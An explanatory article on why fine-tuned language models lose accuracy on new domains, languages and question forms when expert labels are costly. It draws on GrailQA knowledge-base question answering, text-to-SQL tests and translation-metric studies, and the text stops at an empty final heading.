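# Why fine-tuned language models fail on new domains, languages and question types when labelled data is expensive

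## Fine-tuning, costly labels and what counts as a new domain

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a fairly small set of examples so that it does one particular job, such as grading translations or finding clauses in contracts. It starts from a base model, which has already been trained on a very large amount of general text. Each example pairs an input with a label, the correct answer or judgement for that input. In specialist work, a trained person usually has to provide the label, which makes it expensive.

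Developers normally test a fine-tuned model on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model can handle more of the same material, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can handle a new form of question, another language or another country. Some models with good scores fail badly on such material, and others cope. To find out which will happen, developers need labelled examples of the new material, which nobody has made yet.

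### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*. They wanted a model that reads a collector's note about where a plant or fungus came from and returns a latitude and longitude. Their records came from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an online network of museum and herbarium data, and already had coordinates. They wrote each record as a short text containing an instruction, a line naming the country and district, the note itself ("About 300m downstream of bridge over Mangatini Stream, Stockton Plateau") and finally the coordinates.

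Software cuts such a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the input and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that really does come next in the answer and nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes a little more probable. Then it moves on to the following token. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as choosing the weights Φ that maximise

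$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the input, y the answer and y_t its t-th token. The outer sum runs over the fine-tuning examples and nothing else, so performance on any other kind of input has no direct influence on training. Fernando and colleagues processed 32 records at a time and went through the training set three times.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction. Hu and colleagues add a correction BA to a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 32, the rank in the specimen study, has 262,144, or 1.6 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so training begins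 from the base model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Newer variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026) build on this method, and a 2026 survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, describes LoRA as the most widely used approach of its type.

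In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score highly more probable. A program can score answers to a sum with one right result. For matters of judgement, developers usually train a separate reward model on people's rankings of answers, and they add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. RL therefore needs only a way to tell good answers from bad, not the complete answers that a model copies in SFT. That doesn't always make RL cheaper, because the reward-model version needs 100,000 or more ranked responses, according to Szep and colleagues.

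### What changes in a new domain

The word "domain" has no precise definition in language research, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, concede in a review of 449 papers. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, offer a formal one: a domain is a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting input x together with label y. A distribution shift is any difference between the p(x, y) of the training data and that of the data the model meets in use. By this standard almost any two collections of text are different domains, so it helps to split the distribution in two:

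$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor p(x) describes which inputs turn up, and p(y | x) describes which label is right for a given input.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A model that learned to tell praise from complaint in reviews of kettles now meets reviews of headphones. The vocabulary is new, but the rule for judging a sentence is not. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and a compliment to mascara. (They call this "label shift", a name that other writers keep for a change in how common each label is.)

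The distinction matters when the labelling budget is small. Under a covariate shift, the rule a model learned still holds, so it could in principle get everything right without any labels from the new domain. Under a concept shift, it can do so only if something in the input identifies the domain. Adding the words "mascara review", for example, removes the ambiguity. The line naming the district in the specimen prompts plausibly helps in the same way, since "near the bridge" has thousands of right answers if the district is unknown.

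Most real shifts combine more than one kind of change. Most medical knowledge holds everywhere, but Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) point out in *AfriMed-QA* that some communities vaccinate against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, at an earlier or later age because of difficulties with access. A question from such a community may have both unfamiliar wording and a different correct answer.

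Three kinds of shift recur in the evidence on fine-tuned models. The first is a change in the form of the question, as when a model that has learned to find a film's director and a person's birthplace is asked where a film's director was born, which requires both steps. The second is a change of language, usually tested by fine-tuning on English labels and evaluating in other languages. The third is a change of subject or region, such as from news to biomedicine or from Australia to New Zealand. These shifts can easily occur together. The Mexican specimen records that Fernando and colleagues used are in Spanish, so they differ from the Australian ones in both region and language, and a bad result in moving from one to the other would not by itself show which difference caused it.

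"New" here means new relative to the fine-tuning data. The base model's pretraining text may have included plenty of Spanish or biology, but outsiders often can't check because the developers of many large models don't publish that text.

### The generalisation gap and its trap

Researchers usually measure the drop in performance on new data by the generalisation gap, which is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score. A model that scores 90 on familiar data and 75 on new data has a gap of 15 points.

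That number can mislead badly if the new test is simply harder. Calderon and colleagues set out a thought experiment. Suppose the model comes from domain A and scores 75 on domain B, where a model trained on B itself would have scored 80. Then only 5 of the 15 points are a cost of crossing domains, and the remaining 10 reflect B's difficulty. Suppose it also scores 75 on domain C, where a model trained on C would have managed only 70. The gap is again 15 points, yet the outsider has beaten the local model. In general,

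gap = (in-domain score on the old domain − in-domain score on the new one) + (in-domain score on the new one − out-of-domain score)

and only the second bracket measures a failure to generalise. The error can run the other way too. On an easier domain the score may rise while still falling short of what local training would have achieved.

The same researchers measured more than 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks and 21 models. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for 75 to 96 per cent of the variation in the gap in five of the seven tasks. Part of this is because difficulty is one component of the gap, but the result is still a reason to be suspicious of any large drop reported with no other comparison. Difficulty cancels out of the average when every domain serves in turn as the old one and the new one, and some of the remaining losses are large. RoBERTa-large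 fell from an average of 73 points to 49 on judging what a reviewer thinks of a particular product feature, and lost 0.3 points on questions about Wikipedia articles, divided by subject.

This correction requires labelling a training set in the new domain to find out what a locally trained model would score, which is the expense everyone was trying to avoid. A cheaper substitute is to compare against a reference method that never saw the fine-tuning data. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) needed one in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* because they measured how well translation graders agreed with human judges, and that agreement also depends on the quality and number of the test translations. They compared fine-tuned graders with simple formulas that count matching words or characters, and assumed that such formulas work equally well in either domain. The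 unmodified base model can also serve as a reference. If fine-tuning raises its score on the new test, there has been some transfer, however large the gap.

### What labels cost

Expert time is now a bigger obstacle than computing for a project of this kind. Fernando and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on a single graphics processor.

Linguists with medical experience earned $27.50 to $37.50 an hour for the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, which collected about 25,000 judgements across 11 language pairs. The team wanted to test more than one new domain but found the data collection "cost prohibitive". Olatunji and colleagues paid contributors to their African medical question set between $5 and $100 an hour, depending on task difficulty and expertise. Local wages make a large difference. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians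 received 20 taka for each reference answer, which took two or three minutes to write. They therefore earned 400 to 600 taka an hour, while an entry-level government doctor earns about 346.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated in *CUAD* that their dataset of 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses was worth over $2 million. They assumed 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, 5 to 10 minutes per review and a rate of $500 an hour. Those assumptions give a range of about $1.5 million to $3.1 million, which is consistent with their estimate. The figure is what the labour would be worth at the rates of large American law firms, rather than what the project spent. Law students did the labelling after 70 to 100 hours of training each, and experienced lawyers checked it.

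Fernando and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Doherty and others, which found that a person needs 5 to 15 minutes to place one museum specimen record by the point-radius method, which gives a coordinate with a circle of uncertainty around it. The finer shape method takes 15 to 90 minutes. Suppose a museum wants 5,000 labelled records, which was enough for Fernando and colleagues' New Zealand model to outperform older tools. The point-radius method would take between about 420 and 1,250 hours, and the higher figure would keep one person busy for about 31 forty-hour weeks. The shape method would take between 1,250 and 7,500 hours. Fernando and colleagues avoided this work because their records already had coordinates, but a region whose collections have none would have to do it.

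Five thousand is also a modest number. Szep and colleagues report that when developers train a small share of the weights for tasks such as translation and summarisation, the benefit of extra examples tails off only after roughly 10,000 to 40,000. In some experiments, though, 10,000 to 15,000 carefully chosen examples matched the result of a full dataset.

### One pool for training and testing

At these prices, a project tends to buy labels for one domain in one language. All the contracts in CUAD came from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most contracts. Other researchers then reuse the labels. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI agents search a collection of documents, draws on CUAD's clauses five years later. Translation graders are trained mainly on judgements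 collected for WMT, a recurring translation competition whose subjects, such as news, often carry over from one year to the next. Human preference datasets for RL are mostly in English.

The test set usually comes from the same pool as the training data. Hupkes and colleagues write that for decades researchers commonly shuffled the available data and split it at random into training and test sets. Fernando and colleagues split each country's records this way for their main results, using 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for choosing settings and 15 per cent for testing. A random split is a sound way to estimate performance on more data from the same pool, but it can't reveal when a model relies on a pattern peculiar to that pool, because the pattern appears in both the training and test sets. In some well-known collections of paired statements, for instance, the people who wrote the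 contradictory pairs tended to use negations. Models learned to answer "contradiction" when a statement contained a negation, without comparing the two statements, and these answers were often marked correct because the test pairs had the same pattern.

Current advice on fine-tuning with few labels is far from settled. Szep and colleagues warn that narrow specialisation can weaken a model's performance elsewhere, and recommend mixing general instructions into the training data and stopping after two or three passes in most cases. They also favour starting from a model already trained to follow general instructions. Fernando and colleagues, however, found that plain base models did better for their specimens. Szep and colleagues also report that the amount of fine-tuning data matters more when a task is far from what the base model already knows. Such tasks are also likely to have the fewest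 people able to label them.

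## Questions of an unfamiliar form: the GrailQA knowledge-base test

GrailQA contains 64,331 English questions about facts in a large database. *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) divides the test questions into three levels by how much the database query behind each question differs from the queries in the training set. The language and the database stay the same, so GrailQA is a fairly clean test of what happens when only the question changes.

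### From a question to a query

Each fact in Freebase, the knowledge base behind GrailQA, connects an entity (a particular person, place or object) to another entity or to a value such as a number, through a named relation such as "producer". Freebase's schema lists the available relations and the classes that entities belong to, such as Theater. Gu and colleagues used a part of Freebase with over 45 million entities, 2,038 classes and 6,265 relations across 86 subject domains.

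To get an answer out of it, a model has to turn the question into a formal query. Take "Which theatres with room for at least 10,000 people have staged something produced by Bob Boyett?" The query is:

`(AND Theater (AND (GE capacity 10000) (JOIN staged_here (JOIN producer Bob_Boyett))))`

The query is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost JOIN finds everything that Boyett produced, and the next one finds the places that staged any of it. GE, short for "greater than or equal", finds everything with a capacity of at least 10,000. Each AND keeps what two sets have in common, so the result is the theatres that meet both conditions. Writing the query requires no knowledge of theatres, but a single wrong relation name will make the answer wrong.

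### How Gu and colleagues made the questions

Writing queries by hand for 64,000 questions would be very expensive, so the team generated the queries first and then had people write the questions. A program generated queries from the schema, with up to four relations and at most one function, which could be a count, a superlative (the largest or smallest) or a comparison with a number. A graduate student then judged whether a real person might ask each one, and 86.5 per cent passed. A student wrote a plain English question for each query that passed, and a second student checked it.

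Crowd workers reworded these questions for 10 cents each. About four other workers judged whether each rewording was fluent and kept the meaning, and the team threw out 17.4 per cent of the rewordings. Finally, a program swapped in other entities and their everyday names, such as "Obama" for Barack Obama. This turned 4,969 query patterns and 29,457 wordings into 64,331 questions. The team checked a sample and found an error rate of 5.6 per cent.

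At the published rates, all the rewording and checking comes to roughly $5,000. New query patterns were more expensive than new wordings because each pattern took the time of graduate students who knew the field.

### The three levels

A query's schema items are its relations, classes and functions. S_train is the set of all schema items in the training queries, and S_q is the set in the query for a test question q. Entities and numbers are not schema items, so replacing Boyett with another producer doesn't change the level.

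| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations (i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed") | All of S_q is in S_train, and test questions follow the training distribution | Training asks which theatres staged one producer's work, and the test asks about another producer |
| New combinations (compositional) | All of S_q is in S_train, but no training question has this query pattern | The Boyett question, if training covers producers, stagings and capacities but never all together |
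| Unseen parts (zero-shot) | At least one item in S_q is missing from S_train | "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?", when training has no American football |

Half of the test questions are zero-shot, and the remaining levels share the other half equally. Training uses 44,337 questions, validation 6,763 and the final test 13,231. Gu and colleagues created the zero-shot questions by keeping whole subject domains out of training, five for validation and ten for the final test.

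GrailQA has about 13 questions for every query pattern, so the training set usually contains questions that differ from an i.i.d. test question only in wording or entity. For the zero-shot level, the split removes subjects from the training set, not functions. Because people count and compare things in every subject, this level almost certainly tests new vocabulary with few or no new operations, even though an unseen function would also formally make a question zero-shot.

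### Why ranking beat generating

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two models built on BERT, an early pretrained language model. The first, Transduction, generated the query item by item. The second, Ranking, started from the entities named in the question and listed every query within two relations of them, with or without a count. It then scored each query against the question and returned the one with the highest score.

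The main measure was F1, which balances the share of returned answers that are right against the share of right answers returned, averaged over questions. Transduction scored 53.9 on i.i.d. questions, 36.0 on compositional ones and 29.3 on zero-shot ones. Ranking scored 67.0, 53.9 and 55.7. Between i.i.d. questions, which use familiar combinations, and zero-shot questions, which contain unseen parts, Transduction's score fell by almost 25 points and Ranking's by about 11.

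Ranking probably did better because its candidates came from facts that actually surround the entity in question. This excluded most of the queries it had seen in training and might otherwise have fallen back on. Transduction also narrowed its choices, but it used only the schema, which records what kinds of link are possible, not which ones exist. A version of Transduction without BERT favoured familiar relations especially clearly. When asked about the Raiders' home games, it chose the relation for a team's stadium, which had appeared in training.

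That version used GloVe, an older technique that gives each word the same representation in every sentence. On i.i.d. questions the swap made little difference. Transduction fell from 53.9 to 51.6 and Ranking rose from 67.0 to 67.3, so a developer with only an in-domain test would have had almost no reason to prefer BERT. On zero-shot questions, Transduction fell from 29.3 to 3.1 and Ranking fell from 55.7 to 33.8.

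Ranking was safer but handled a narrower range of questions. Its candidate lists covered only about 80 per cent of questions, because the number of possible queries becomes enormous beyond two relations. It also struggled with questions like "which chemical element was first discovered?", which name no entity to start from, and Transduction did much better on superlatives and comparisons. This weakness has little effect on the overall averages, since 83 per cent of GrailQA questions involve no function. In a sample of 100 Ranking errors, 34 came from missing candidates, 33 from failing to identify the right entity and 26 from choosing the wrong relation.

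Training on GrailQA also helped on WebQ, a smaller set of questions that people had typed into Google. The Ranking model scored 53 on WebQ after fine-tuning on a tenth of the WebQ training data, roughly 300 questions, and 65 if it had trained on GrailQA first. It scored 67 with the full WebQ training set and no GrailQA. These figures assume that the model is given the right entities, but they suggest that a large set of labels from one source can replace most of the labels from another.

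### Which gaps have closed

SG-KBQA, the system in *Beyond Seen Data* (2025), has since surpassed those scores. It fine-tunes an eight-billion-weight Llama model to write queries. Its September 2024 entry tops the leaderboard on DKI Lab's *GrailQA* website, with scores of 91.6, 85.1 and 80.8 on the three levels. These are directly comparable with the original scores because the leaderboard uses the final test set, whose answers remain secret.

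Generating queries is no longer the weak option. The loss on new combinations is half that of the old Ranking model, at 6.5 points compared with 13.1. The loss on unseen parts is almost the same, at 10.8 points compared with 11.3, even though the zero-shot score is 25 points higher.

Much of SG-KBQA's strength on unseen parts of the knowledge base comes from listing, beside each candidate relation in the prompt, the class of thing the relation starts from and the class it leads to. Removing these descriptions lowered the validation score only from 94.6 to 92.9 on i.i.d. questions, but from 87.9 to 73.9 on zero-shot questions. A model can apparently use a relation absent from its training data if the input states what the relation connects.

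Work from 2026 mostly reports scores on the validation set, which is public and easier at the zero-shot level (SG-KBQA scores 87.9 there and 80.8 on the final test). In *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why new combinations remain hard. When an older system, TIARA, chose a wrong relation or class while building a multi-step query, it usually made its first mistake at the first step and almost never recovered. Their method, SALR, carries several candidates forward inside the model before it writes anything. Adding SALR to a Llama model raised its score by 2.9 points on compositional questions and lowered it by 0.4 on i.i.d. ones.

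Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, instead trained an agent that builds the query one operation at a time and receives the knowledge base's results after each. They used reinforcement learning, with extra guidance from the steps of the correct query. When *KBQA-R1* (2025), an earlier agent of the same design, had to produce all its steps at once without these intermediate results, its overall F1 fell from 86.1 to 49.8. The results help in much the same way as Ranking, by keeping the model close to facts that exist.

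Sun and colleagues also gave general models the same set of operations, without fine-tuning them for the task. Claude 4.6 Sonnet performed best.

| System | Test set | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction | Final test | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Ranking | Final test | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| SG-KBQA | Final test | 91.6 | 85.1 | 80.8 |
| SALR with TIARA's retriever | Validation | 92.8 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
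| GAPD | Validation | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, prompted | 200 validation questions | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |

GAPD's small losses between levels may understate the remaining gap, because GAPD receives the correct entities as part of its input. This removes a source of error that accounted for a third of Ranking's mistakes. SALR, by contrast, has to work from retrieved candidates.

The four prompted models had no GrailQA fine-tuning, so the division into familiar and unfamiliar questions should make little difference to their scores. All four nevertheless scored 8 to 15 points higher on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, so the zero-shot questions in the validation set are evidently easier. Calderon and colleagues described this problem with raw gaps, and Claude's scores can serve as the reference for difficulty. GAPD leads Claude by 25 points on familiar combinations,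 18 on new ones and 7 on unseen parts. Easier questions leave less room for a lead, but GAPD also closes a shrinking share of the gap between Claude's score and a perfect one: 80 per cent, 58 per cent and 38 per cent respectively. Fine-tuning still helps with unseen domains, but much less than a five-point drop in raw score would suggest.

The samples are small, however. The published percentages are consistent with 50 i.i.d., 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions, so the compositional score could easily be ten points off. Stronger general models have also come out since. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) also used a small sample, 600 random GrailQA questions, and later papers print its scores beside results from the full validation set.

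Part of fine-tuned models' advantage on familiar questions may come from learning the peculiarities of one knowledge base. *CompoST* (2025), a test built on another knowledge base, DBpedia, notes that a correct query depends on the particular way everyday words map to the database's vocabulary, which a model can learn through fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models did much better than prompted ones on this test too, but still had substantial trouble beyond their training data.

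### Unseen databases and unseen SQL

Most organisations keep their data in tables and query them in a language called SQL. Text-to-SQL models translate questions into SQL, and some transfer succeeds here too. *DualSQL* (2026) trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on a collection of database questions called BIRD and also tested them on another, Spider. The eight-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 60.9 to 71.1 per cent on BIRD and from 78.9 to 83.1 per cent on Spider. The gain on Spider was smaller partly because the model made fewer errors there to begin with. Training removed about a quarter of the errors on BIRD and a fifth on Spider.

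*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) separated the kinds of novelty more carefully. Its database records which objects in a photograph led an image classifier to its decision, and users ask questions like "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" The researchers wrote 24 query templates, and a program filled them in to make 50,000 training pairs without human labelling. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, and counted an answer as correct if the query returned the right result.

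| What is new in the test | Questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular question | 500 | 95.2 |
| The database's object names, with the same table layout | 500 | 89.6 |
| The phrasing, including negations and multi-step wording | 182 | 45.1 |
| The SQL constructs needed | 118 | 19.5 |

The score fell by less than 6 points when the vocabulary was completely different. This is encouraging, although a database with a different table layout would be a harder test. The unmodified Gemma model scored 0.2 per cent, but it is a poor baseline because it rarely produced valid SQL in the required format. Handwritten matching rules scored 74.4 per cent on the first test, a better baseline for judging what fine-tuning added.

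### New words and new operations

How similar two questions look is a bad guide to whether a model trained on one can answer the other. "Which theatres hold at least 10,000 people?" and "List the theatres with room for 10,000 or more" look quite different, but they are paraphrases, so the same query answers both. Changing "Which" to "How many" in the first question barely changes the wording, but the query must now count the theatres.

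Gu and colleagues tested paraphrase separately from their three levels. They grouped questions that shared a query pattern and calculated two scores. One counted a group as correct if the model got any of its questions right, and the other only if it got all of them right. The closer the two scores, the less the wording and the choice of entity matter. The two scores were generally closer for the BERT models than for the GloVe models.

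The GLARE results show that the two abilities can differ widely. When Vasu and Mangannavar replaced words with synonyms, the model still answered 89.3 per cent of questions correctly, and 94.1 per cent of its answers stayed the same under rewording. However, the training data already contained synonyms of this sort. The model answered only 12 per cent of informal questions ("yo how many") correctly, so even its robustness to paraphrase depended on the kind of paraphrase.

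The 19.5 per cent for new SQL averages two very different results. Twenty of the 118 questions needed only known pieces in a new arrangement, such as several filters in a row, and the model got all of them right. The other 98 needed something it had never produced, such as ranking rows within a group or comparing one quantity with another. The published rates imply that it answered three of these correctly. Model size made little difference. Across both groups of unfamiliar questions, Gemma 2 scored 35.0 per cent with nine billion weights and 34.3 per cent with 27 billion.

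Nearly all of the wrong queries ran without an error. When a question required an unfamiliar operation, the model used the closest familiar template instead. For a user this is arguably worse than a crash, because the system returns a plausible answer to a different question, though Vasu and Mangannavar call it "graceful degradation". Sun and colleagues describe a milder case from their training runs, in which the query should have returned only islands larger than a given one but also allowed islands of equal size.

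This pattern fits how fine-tuning works. For a paraphrase, the model only has to map new wording to a query it has already practised, but a new operation requires output that it was never trained to produce and that training may have made less likely. A model that has learned to ignore differences in wording might even ignore the one word that signals the new operation.

Fixing GLARE takes little work once someone knows which operation is missing. They add a template for it, and the program generates new training pairs. But neither a paraphrase test nor GrailQA's official split would show which operation is missing. GrailQA contains 3,463 counting questions, so a researcher could remove them all from training and see whether a model can still count.

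## Automatic translation graders meet biomedical text

A translation metric is a program that scores machine translations so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read all the output. It compares a translated sentence with the source sentence, a human translation called the reference, or both. Many of the best metrics are language models fine-tuned on human judgements, mostly from the WMT competition. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether such metrics still agree with experts on biomedical text.

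### Three ways to score a translation

The oldest metrics compare the strings in a translation with those in a reference translation. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences the two share, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. These formulas have no trained weights, and they give little or no credit for a good synonym.

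BERTScore and Prism use no human scores. BERTScore uses a base model to represent each word of the translation and the reference as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence, and then measures how closely the two sets of vectors match. Prism uses the probability that a paraphrasing or translation model gives to the translated sentence.

COMET passes the source, the translation and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual base model, which produces one vector for each. A small network turns the three vectors into a score, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and a human score. The first stage of training uses direct assessments, in which people rate a translation from 0 to 100, and the second uses expert error annotations.

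### How experts mark errors, and how to measure agreement

The expert method is called MQM (multidimensional quality metrics). An annotator highlights each error in a sentence and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A minor error, which readers can easily correct, usually deducts one point, while a major error, which interferes with understanding, deducts five. Zouhar and colleagues added a "critical" level for errors that make a text unusable, such as changing a device's highest temperature setting to its lowest, but scored these as major errors to keep their results consistent with older data.

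Kendall's tau then measures whether a metric puts translations in the same order as the experts. Suppose four translations have these scores:

| Translation | Expert penalty | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.91 |
| B | 1 | 0.78 |
| C | 5 | 0.84 |
| D | 10 | 0.40 |

There are six possible pairs. The metric orders five of them correctly and gets one wrong, because it prefers C to B. Without ties, the formula is

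$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A coin toss would average zero. Real metrics do much worse than this example when they judge single sentences. A tau of 0.3 means that the metric orders about 65 pairs in every 100 correctly.

### The biomedical test

In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics competition wrote that fine-tuned metrics were "robust to different domains". Zouhar and colleagues suspected that the metrics looked robust partly because WMT's subjects change little.

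For the new domain, the researchers used abstracts of biomedical papers that 21 systems had translated for WMT in 2021. The existing reference translations were unreliable because non-native speakers or machines might have written them, so the team commissioned new ones and had other linguists check and correct them. Forty-six annotators with experience of biomedical texts made roughly 25,000 judgements. Each document was assigned to a single annotator, who rated every version of it, so that differences between annotators would not affect the ranking of its translations.

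In the biomedical test set, 72 per cent of translated segments had no errors, compared with 45 per cent in the WMT set, but the faulty segments had worse errors on average. Because translation quality differed between the two sets, Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over the average of three string-matching metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER.

| Metric | Type | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical |
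|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | String matching | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | String matching | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER | String matching | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | Base model, no human scores | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Prism without a reference | Base model, no human scores | 0.121 | 0.267 |
| COMET 2021, direct assessments only | Fine-tuned | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET 2021, with expert annotations | Fine-tuned | 0.328 | 0.249 |
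| BLEURT | Fine-tuned | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| GEMBA | Prompted language model | 0.280 | 0.159 |

The seven fine-tuned metrics in the study led the string formulas by an average of 0.145 on WMT text but 0.051 on biomedical text, a drop of almost two-thirds. BERTScore's lead shrank by about a fifth, from 0.074 to 0.059.

COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text, at 0.284. A laboratory that switched to BLEU because of this study would score its translations less accurately. But COMET's lead over the best metric not trained on human scores was only 0.017, compared with 0.112 on WMT text. Relying on the in-domain test would also have meant choosing the wrong version of COMET, because the version with expert annotations came first on WMT text but clearly trailed the simpler version on biomedical text.

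### How much depends on the yardstick

This comparison assumes that string formulas work equally well in both domains. Because it subtracts one tau from another, it also assumes that equal differences in tau represent equal differences in quality.

Relying on string formulas as a baseline looks doubtful, because the three formulas did not all move in the same direction. On biomedical text, BLEU's tau rose by 0.079, while TER's fell by 0.040. The fine-tuned metrics' average lead drops from 0.152 to 0.007 when measured against BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone. The lead shrinks in both cases, but by how much is very uncertain.

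It is also unclear how unusual the biomedical vocabulary was. Zouhar and colleagues measured the overlap between two domains by dividing the number of shared words by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Biomedical text had the lowest average overlap with the WMT domains, at 0.436. But two WMT domains, news and e-commerce, overlapped less with each other (0.349) than either did with biomedical text. Unfamiliar words alone probably don't explain the result.

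The study also covered only one new domain and examined only scores for single segments. It included too few translation systems to test whether the metrics would still rank whole systems correctly.

### Looking for the cause

Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET on three language pairs to find the cause of the weakness. One possibility was forgetting, in which a model loses competence in one domain as it trains on another. If so, COMET's performance on biomedical text should rise at first and then drop as training on WMT data continues.

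COMET was already weaker on biomedical text after one pass through the direct assessments, when its tau was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. Eight further passes through the expert annotations changed little, with tau at 0.323 on WMT text and 0.270 on biomedical text.

Training on WMT's judgements still helped on biomedical text, but much less than in the domain they came from. COMET and BERTScore use the same base model, and the 2021 version of COMET trained only on direct assessments beat BERTScore by 0.057 on biomedical text.

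Zouhar and colleagues next tested whether the base model, XLM-RoBERTa, had been trained on too little medical text. They trained it further on medical papers and other medical text, and separately on news commentary, until it predicted such text better. BERTScore improved with the base model, but COMET did not, so they concluded that the fine-tuning stage was holding COMET back. That seems right, but COMET did not improve on WMT text either, so we learn more from the experiment about COMET in general than about its particular trouble with biomedical text.

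Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to the training data raised tau on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first thousand supplied more than 60 per cent of the total gain. By comparison, the WMT training set contained about 71,000 expert judgements. In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues that models which grade translations without a reference are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce labels like these.

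It is less clear what COMET learned from the local judgements. Language errors, such as bad grammar and spelling, made up 66 per cent of the errors in the biomedical set and 47 per cent in the WMT set. Errors of meaning made up 18 and 44 per cent respectively. Some of this difference must come from the translations themselves, but different people marked the two sets under slightly different instructions. The local judgements came from the same small group of annotators as the test, with two to four people per language pair, so COMET may have learned their marking habits as well as the domain. If so, part of the shift was in p(y | x), the relation between a translation and its score, and training on more medical text alone could not have fixed that part.

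### Domains and language families in India

A larger dataset from India avoids some of these problems because a single project collected all the ratings. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues, 2025) reports about a million ratings from 275 people, who had to pass a reading test in the source language. Removing unreliable raters and averaging the scores for each translation left 221,941 labelled translations from English or Hindi into 13 Indian languages.

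The publicly available COMET model already transferred fairly well. Its average tau was 0.44, compared with 0.29 for BLEU and 0.27 for chrF, although WMT's direct assessments include only four Indian languages. Fine-tuning on all the new training data raised tau to 0.51. Using a tenth of the data, roughly 950 labels for each translation direction, raised it to 0.47, and using three-quarters gave the same 0.51 as the full set.

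Ahsan and colleagues then fine-tuned COMET on one part of the data and tested it on another. They compared two subjects, governance and health, and two language families. The Indo-Aryan family includes Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and the Dravidian family includes Tamil, Telugu and Kannada.

| Test set | Public COMET | Fine-tuned on the other group | Fine-tuned on the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
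| Governance | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Health | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Dravidian languages | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Indo-Aryan languages | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the score of a locally trained model, which allows the comparison that Calderon and colleagues recommend. In every row, labels from the other group were better than no Indian labels, and they provided very roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the gain from local labels.

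The losses between subjects may be slightly exaggerated. Ahsan and colleagues allowed a source sentence to appear in both training and test data with different translations, because a stricter rule would have removed almost half of the dataset. A health model tested on health had therefore already been trained on some of the source sentences, an advantage that the governance model presumably lacked.

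Indo-Aryan labels helped more with Dravidian languages than Dravidian labels did with Indo-Aryan ones, but there were almost three times as many Indo-Aryan labels, which could explain the difference. A model fine-tuned only on translations from English scored 0.44 on translations from Hindi, compared with 0.47 for one fine-tuned on translations from Hindi. Ahsan and colleagues concluded that having labels in the right target language matters more than having labels with the right source language.

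### Languages with no human scores

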